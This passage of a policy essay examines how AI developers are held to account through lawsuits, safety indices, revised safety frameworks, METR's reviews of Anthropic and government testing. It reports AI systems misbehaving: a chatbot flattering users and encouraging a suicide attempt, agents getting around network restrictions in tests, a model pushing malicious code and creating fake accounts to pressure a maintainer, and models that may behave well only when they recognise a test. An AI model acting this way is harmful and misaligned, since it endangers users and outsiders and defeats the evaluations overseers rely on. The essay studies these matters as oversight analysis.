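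Private lawsuits began before most of these. In November 2025 two legal groups filed seven suits in California on behalf of teenagers and adults, claiming that OpenAI had released its GPT-4o model too early despite internal warnings that it flattered and manipulated users (summarised in MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts*, 2025). The same groups represent a man who survived a suicide attempt. Tech Justice Law's *Complaint* alleges that the chatbot confirmed his religious delusions for weeks and then encouraged the attempt.

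Lawyers in these cases use ordinary product liability law. They argue that the product's design was defective, that OpenAI should have warned users, and that it was careless. National Law Review points out that the design argument is difficult because a plaintiff usually has to identify the faulty part of a design, and no specific piece of programming leads to a particular chatbot answer. This may help a developer defend a single sentence, but it helps less if the plaintiff objects to a general choice, such as training a model to be very agreeable or letting it continue a conversation with someone in crisis.

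Causation may be harder to prove than a defect. The man in this case already had a bipolar disorder diagnosis and a brain injury, so a jury would have to decide how much of the harm came from ChatGPT. The same problem arises when a user hurts someone else. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* covers a woman's claim that the chatbot reinforced her stalker's delusions and that OpenAI knew he was dangerous. Proof that OpenAI knew could matter a lot, because a company that was specifically warned can't easily argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

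All of this will take time. In March 2026, OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss or pause a suit over a murder-suicide because California's courts had just combined similar cases, according to Mealey's *OpenAI Says State Action Should Take Lead In ChatGPT Murder-Suicide Case* (2026). Combining cases saves work, but it can also make many plaintiffs wait for a few early trials.

### Anthropic's copyright settlement

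The largest known payment by a frontier developer in such a case settled a copyright lawsuit. Authors sued Anthropic in 2024 for copying their books, including copies from pirate websites. In June 2025 a federal judge ruled that training a model on books was fair use and didn't need the authors' permission, but that building a permanent library of pirated copies was not fair use. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion for about 500,000 books, or roughly $3,000 each, and to destroy the pirated files. The Rio Times reported in November 2026 that the settlement had received final approval in July.

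The sum is 1,500 times the maximum fine for one violation of SB 53. It is also slightly more than Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2025, when the company made the deal. By late 2026, Anthropic was taking in that much about every eight days.

The settlement changed how Anthropic builds models less than its size suggests. The judge had allowed training on books that a company buys, so developers mainly had to pay for their copies. This is a real cost, but a small one compared with computing. Copyright law also doesn't address safety risks, such as a model escaping a sandbox.

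### Have courts constrained developers more than AI laws have?

Developers have so far paid more in lawsuits than in penalties under the new laws. Anthropic's settlement alone is larger than the €900 million maximum in the example, and no developer is known to have paid anything under SB 53 or the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models.

The comparison is a bit unfair to the new laws. The authors' lawsuit took almost two years to reach an approved settlement, while the EU has had its enforcement powers for only four months. Lawyers can also use decades of earlier rulings to estimate what a copyright or consumer protection case is worth, but nobody can do this yet for a violation of a safety framework.

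SB 53 and the AI Act also constrain developers in ways other than money. They have made developers publish frameworks, write risk assessments and answer an authority's questions without anyone having to be hurt first. A lawsuit over a dangerous model usually requires a victim. If a developer's agents disabled their own monitoring but did no damage, no private person would have much to sue over. An AI law can still require a report in such a case, as SB 53 does in narrow circumstances.

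Courts are better at uncovering what a company would rather not publish. Plaintiffs can demand internal emails and question executives under oath, whereas California's Office of Emergency Services has to work from the summaries that developers send it. Bonta issued his subpoenas under his general powers as attorney general, and his complaint that OpenAI barely answered them suggests that these powers also have limits, at least until a judge orders the company to comply.

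The new laws and the older ones also reinforce each other. When a developer publishes the safety framework that SB 53 requires, prosecutors can compare its promises with its conduct, and unfair competition cases are usually based on broken promises. Courts can also keep AI laws in force while developers challenge them. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reports that in March 2026 a judge refused to block a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data. xAI's challenge to the law continues.

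No court or AI law is known to have kept a frontier model off the market for safety reasons, though the US government did so with an export order in June 2026. Bonta's case could come closest if a judge orders OpenAI to change how it tests models by a set date. But OpenAI would probably appeal, and the models that attacked Hugging Face would be long out of date by the time the appeal ended.

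## Do developers keep their safety commitments, and who can check?

Most of the evidence on whether developers keep their safety promises comes from researchers who score the companies, because regulators and courts have examined only a few incidents so far. The scores are mostly mediocre, but they depend largely on what companies publish. A company that keeps a promise without publishing proof may therefore get a low score, and one that publishes a great deal may still be careless.

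### The White House commitments

The most direct test is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which scored all 16 companies that signed the commitments. Seven signed in July 2023, eight that September, and Apple in July 2024. The researchers divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company gives access to its model weights only to staff who need it. A company got a point if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed it had done what it promised. News reports, leaks and outside analysis didn't count.

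The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, or 25 of the 30 points, and Apple scored lowest with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The top six companies were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon.

Companies scored lowest on protecting their model weights from theft. The average was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. These scores are weak evidence of poor security. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a zero may mean only that the company disclosed nothing. Companies have good reason not to describe their defences to thieves, and only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything. Some signatories also develop few models of their own, so they had little to protect.

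A high score can also mislead, because a company can earn points for what it was already doing. OpenAI had outsiders test GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023, four months before it promised the White House that it would do this kind of testing. The study therefore can't show whether the pledge changed anything. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies report on what they did for each commitment, perhaps six months after signing. They also want more precisely worded commitments, since it's hard to tell when a company has "empowered" its trust and safety teams.

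### The Safety Index and the Transparency Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is broader and more recent. It covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas. Seven experts read evidence collected up to 3 June 2026, including survey answers from five of the companies, and graded each company in each area. The overall scores use the American scale, on which an A is worth 4.0 and an F 0.

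| Company | Overall | Score | Safety framework | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F |

"Existential safety" covers a company's plans and research for keeping control of AI far more capable than today's. The letter grades make some small differences look bigger than they are. OpenAI fell from a C+ in the previous edition to a C, but it was only 0.02 points short of a C+.

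These grades are expert opinions, and the experts chose how to weigh the evidence. On some of the indicators, companies can also gain credit for agreeing with the institute, which campaigns for stricter AI policy. For example, they can gain credit for answering the institute's own survey or endorsing a 2025 statement on superintelligence. One of the seven experts, Sneha Revanur, runs Encode, a group that lobbies for AI laws. For readers who disagree with the institute about policy, the evidence behind the grades is probably a better guide than the grades themselves.

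Some of that evidence needs no expert judgement. Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, signed the Seoul commitments in 2024 and so promised to publish a safety framework by February 2025. According to the Future of Life Institute, it still had none in June 2026. This is one of the clearest broken promises in the field, and the company faced no consequences for it.

Stanford's index has a narrower scope and measures only how much developers disclose. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, and the average fell to 40 from 58 the year before. The average fell partly because the researchers made several indicators stricter, added new ones, and scored companies such as xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba for the first time (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025). Seven companies wrote their own transparency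 reports for the index, while the researchers had to compile reports for the other six, including Anthropic (Stanford CRFM, *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers*, 2025).

aicatnews' *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* ranked IBM first and xAI and Midjourney last. Yet IBM was one of the 11 companies that scored zero for weight security in the White House study. The results can both be right, because a company can be open about its training data while disclosing nothing about how it secures its model weights.

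Customers cannot learn from either index how safely a particular model will behave, and eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) gives the same caution. For example, OpenAI led the Safety Index in risk assessment because of its wide range of tests and its work with outside testers. The panel considered evidence up to 3 June. By then, agents in OpenAI's own tests were already getting around network restrictions, but the panel had no way of knowing. Scorers who rely on published documents can reward a company for running many tests without learning that agents are getting around the restrictions in one of them.

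Scoring companies on their compliance with the newer laws will be harder in some ways, because some of the best evidence, such as California's incident reports and the EU's Model Reports, goes to officials. California also still has to settle how detailed a framework should be, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*, so a researcher would first have to pick a standard. Even then, two careful readers of the same framework can disagree about whether the company followed it, as the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex showed.

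### How the promises change

A company that can rewrite its safety commitments can avoid breaking them by changing them first. Anthropic and OpenAI have both revised their safety frameworks several times since 2023, and some of the changes made the rules stricter.

| Subject | 2023 version | Later version | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: stopping | Pause training or delay release if safeguards fall behind the model's abilities | No promise to do this regardless of competitors (2026) | Loosened |
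| Anthropic: testing for gradual improvements | At least every three months | Every six months (2024) | Loosened |
| Anthropic: explaining its risks | No regular public risk report | Regular risk reports, with some outside review (2026) | Tightened |
| OpenAI: persuasion | One of four risks that the framework tracks | No longer tracked (2025) | Dropped |
| OpenAI: reckless rivals | No exception | May adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable ones (2025) | Loosened |
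| OpenAI: AI that improves AI | Part of a general category on autonomy | A category of its own (2025) | Tightened |

Anthropic also narrowed its security standard in May 2025, shortly before it released Claude Opus 4, so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. The timing looks bad because a company that can't meet a standard by launch day is tempted to change it, and outsiders can't easily distinguish this from a sensible correction.

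The 2023 policy required Anthropic to pause if its safeguards weren't ready, whatever its rivals were doing. Version 3, from February 2026, dropped that requirement, which is the most important change. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a later exchange in which Nathan Calvin of Encode lists the change among Anthropic's failings and Dario Amodei defends it as necessary for flexibility. Amodei argues more broadly that Anthropic can raise standards across the industry much more effectively if it stays at the frontier.

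OpenAI gave different reasons for its changes. It planned to deal with persuasion through its usage policies and misuse investigations. It said that if it used the exception for reckless rivals, it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

Anthropic's argument is coherent, but it would have been just as good in 2023, when the company made the promise anyway. Since then, the main change has been how much the company would lose by keeping it. A promise to stop is only useful if it binds when a company has a lot to lose by stopping, and the companies gave it up as that became a real prospect. The Future of Life Institute finds that Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened their pause pledges too, and that some of the four companies now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Its reviewers call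 this a "moving goalpost".

A company without such a pledge may still slow down. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some of their training to improve safety after the break-ins of summer 2026. The old pledges were weaker than they looked, because each company decided for itself whether its safeguards were adequate. The public lost a statement it could quote back at the company, which had some value but never guaranteed that the company would slow down.

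The frameworks have grown broader, but that doesn't help much if the people who want to launch a model can overrule the people who assess its risks. Google DeepMind's framework now covers manipulation, misalignment and the use of models inside the company, but the Future of Life Institute still can't tell which body there could halt a release without the executives' agreement. The institute also wants OpenAI to end its leaders' power to override the company's Safety Advisory Group.

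Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concludes that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have a durable replacement. SB 53 partly replaces it by requiring large developers to follow their published frameworks. But Calvin points out that Anthropic wrote a separate "frontier compliance framework" alongside its scaling policy, and says this framework contains no binding provisions on internal use. If that is the framework California enforces, the stricter promises in the scaling policy probably remain voluntary. Amodei defends the compliance framework on grounds of flexibility as well.

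### Promises that break unnoticed

A developer can also break a commitment without knowing it. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its filters meant to block help with chemical and biological weapons had a gap it had failed to notice for eleven months, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anyone scoring the company's documents during those months would have found a policy on such filters and given it credit.

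Preparing for outside scrutiny can uncover incidents that a developer's own checks missed. Anthropic's first search of its test records found only three of the four break-ins by Claude models. Staff found the fourth in August, in a set of records the search had missed, while they were gathering material to share with the evaluator METR. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the much larger search that followed. It covered about 481 million transcripts, of which Claude examined 9.2 million more closely, and found no further cases of similar severity. This was a serious effort, but Anthropic was still using its own model to check its own models' behaviour.

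### What METR found at Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit, has had more access to frontier developers than almost any other outsider. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on the risk that AI agents inside these companies could start operating outside the companies' control. In May, METR (2026) also reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research, and found that the company's report didn't adequately support it.

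Its autumn reviews were of Anthropic's next risk report, a 186-page document covering February to July 2026. In it, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

| | Review of misalignment risk, 20 October | Assessment of research speed, 5 November |
|---|---|---|
| What METR saw | Anthropic's internal version of the risk report | Internal data and interviews with researchers, from 12 August to 29 October |
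| Anthropic's control over publication | Could veto or redact the review, but did neither | Could redact non-public information, and removed most of the key evidence |
| Main conclusion | Risk probably low, but the report can't confidently rule out misalignment | Models improving about twice as fast as before |

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, only on the report itself, and call the review "relatively lightweight". Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low. But they believed this mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training.

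In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment that nobody has noticed is very unlikely, and that monitoring would probably limit the harm if the company were wrong. Jurkovic and colleagues found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

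One limitation Anthropic lists is that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. A model that behaves well only when it notices a test would produce the same results as one that always behaves well, so good test results can't prove that a model behaves well outside tests.

An assurance based on limited capability also weakens with every new model, so it matters how fast the models are improving, which was the subject of METR's November work. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the gain probably came from AI helping with the research. METR says much of the evidence has several plausible interpretations, so the estimate is a judgement with wide margins.

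*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes METR's access at Anthropic in more detail. METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and internal training metrics, and it learned when models became available to most of Anthropic's staff. It did not try the unreleased models and had not asked to. Anthropic could decline individual requests, but the access went further than METR had expected.

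Then Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose that evidence had been redacted, and include a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing but can't check the reasoning.

A companion piece, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold in Anthropic's framework. In the public risk report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".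 METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the report's leading indicators.

Anthropic's public sentence was defensible because the company's best estimate was below two, and it thought that estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. But the sentence was misleading about how close the call was.

### Government testers

Government testers don't depend on developers for their salaries, and some have security clearances that let them test for weapons knowledge that should not be published. But they still mostly depend on developers for access, because CAISI's agreements are voluntary and the AI Office's power to demand access is only a few months old.

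Government tests can also go wrong. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute was testing Claude Mythos 5 with internet access and without its usual cyber safeguards. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute said no harm resulted, but it had mistakenly exposed a member of the public to a dangerous model, much as the companies had.

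When the institute replayed the scenario in a follow-up, newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the institute and Anthropic disagree about whether the newer models had learned to behave better or to recognise a test. If experts who have the transcripts can't agree, a government certificate that a model passed should carry limited weight. Records of how the model behaves in ordinary use would help to settle the question, but the developer holds them.

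Governments also draw on the same small pool of experts as the companies. METR is a partner of the British institute and gives technical help to the EU's AI Office, and it also works with the developers that these bodies supervise. This spreads scarce knowledge, but it means two apparently separate opinions about a model may come from the same source.

### Four ways to check a developer's word

| Method | Independence | Access | Cost |
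|---|---|---|---|
| Paid auditors | Limited, because the developer chooses and pays them | Internal documents and records, if the law or contract requires it | Falls on the developer, which can easily afford it |
| Evaluators inside the company | Limited while the company can end the arrangement | Close to that of the company's own staff | Several rare specialists for months |
| Government testing | Strong towards the company, weaker towards politicians | Usually the model, with few internal records | Falls on taxpayers, and governments struggle to match the industry's pay |
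| Whistleblowers | Strong once they decide to speak | Whatever their job lets them see | Almost nothing for the public, possibly a career for the employee |

Paid audits work best for questions of fact, such as whether a company ran the tests its framework requires. Illinois will require roughly this kind of check from 2028. Audits work less well for judging whether those tests were any good.

Evaluators inside the company can also look at that. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, reports that six people from METR have company hardware, a place to work, and nearly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. The article also reports that Anthropic cannot veto the publication of their risk analysis. This improves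 on the terms of the October review, which Anthropic could have blocked entirely.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, Anthropic can revoke METR's authority at will, and the people involved are too close to each other. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with similar ties might have to withdraw from an audit. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, but Gyges objects that a bank can't dismiss its supervisor.

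Gyges is right about authority, and the comparison with banks makes the arrangement look better than it is. The record gives less support to the charge that METR is too friendly. METR rejected one of Anthropic's arguments in May, called its misalignment case far from adequate in October, and said in November that the company had plausibly crossed its own warning line. An evaluator under Anthropic's influence would have been less critical. But Anthropic chooses which evaluators to invite, and a different one might be more lenient. Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially. It is also using Accenture, a consulting firm that doesn't clearly meet that standard because it helps its own clients adopt Claude.

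Rosenbacke and colleagues interpret the bank comparison more hopefully. Banking supervision also began as an agreement among the banks themselves, and the law made it binding only later. On this view, voluntary access is a reasonable start if legislators then take away the company's power to end it. Amodei's proposed law would require embedded evaluators, so Anthropic at least says it would accept losing that power.

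The bigger problem may be that checking is too slow. METR's assessment of one question at one company took 12 weeks from first access to publication. Rosenbacke and colleagues want developers to publish how long a system takes to build and how long it takes to check. If AI research is moving twice as fast, six embedded people will need help, probably from AI, to avoid describing the previous generation of models.

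Whistleblowers can report things auditors didn't plan to ask about, such as a manager telling staff to leave something out. But they can't provide regular checks, and companies can discourage them. The Future of Life Institute rates Meta's written whistleblowing policy as reasonable but says the company undermines it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

The methods cover different failures, so a legislator who could adopt only two should probably choose strong whistleblower protection and evaluators with a legal right to stay at the company. The evaluators would see how the company normally works, and employees could tell them where to look. Government testing is worth adding for weapons risks, where the testers need classified knowledge.

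### Reasons for secrecy, and replies

Developers give two main reasons for withholding evidence. Some details could help criminals, such as how to get past a safeguard. Others are commercially sensitive, and Anthropic mentions information about computing power and training. It said its redactions in November targeted information that "could accelerate other AI developers". People who think AI is advancing too fast also have a safety reason to want the fastest laboratory's methods kept from the others.

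Cotra, who works at METR, replies that outsiders need the evidence and not just a verdict. Companies could then copy each other's safety measures, which they can't do from today's vague reports. Scientists who don't profit from faster progress could join the argument about how much risk is acceptable. Readers could also judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly one. Cotra thinks talk of "verifying" safety claims is premature, because most are too imprecise to prove or disprove. She would rather have evaluators investigate open questions and publish what they find, though she accepts that some redaction is unavoidable.

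Her argument works well for most safety evidence. A developer that explains how often its monitoring misses a misbehaving agent gives rivals little commercial help, and it is good if they improve their own monitoring as a result. The argument is weaker for METR's November assessment. Evidence that AI has doubled the speed of research also contains some information about how to achieve that, so it would be odd to publish it in the name of caution.

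Even there, a company has options between publishing everything and asking to be trusted. It could show the same evidence to a second evaluator or a government body and let each publish its own conclusion. It could also release the evidence after a year, when the methods are no longer new. Neither reason for secrecy applies to the difference between the two versions of the August report, since no rival could have trained a better model by learning that Anthropic thought its speed-up might already be more than twofold.
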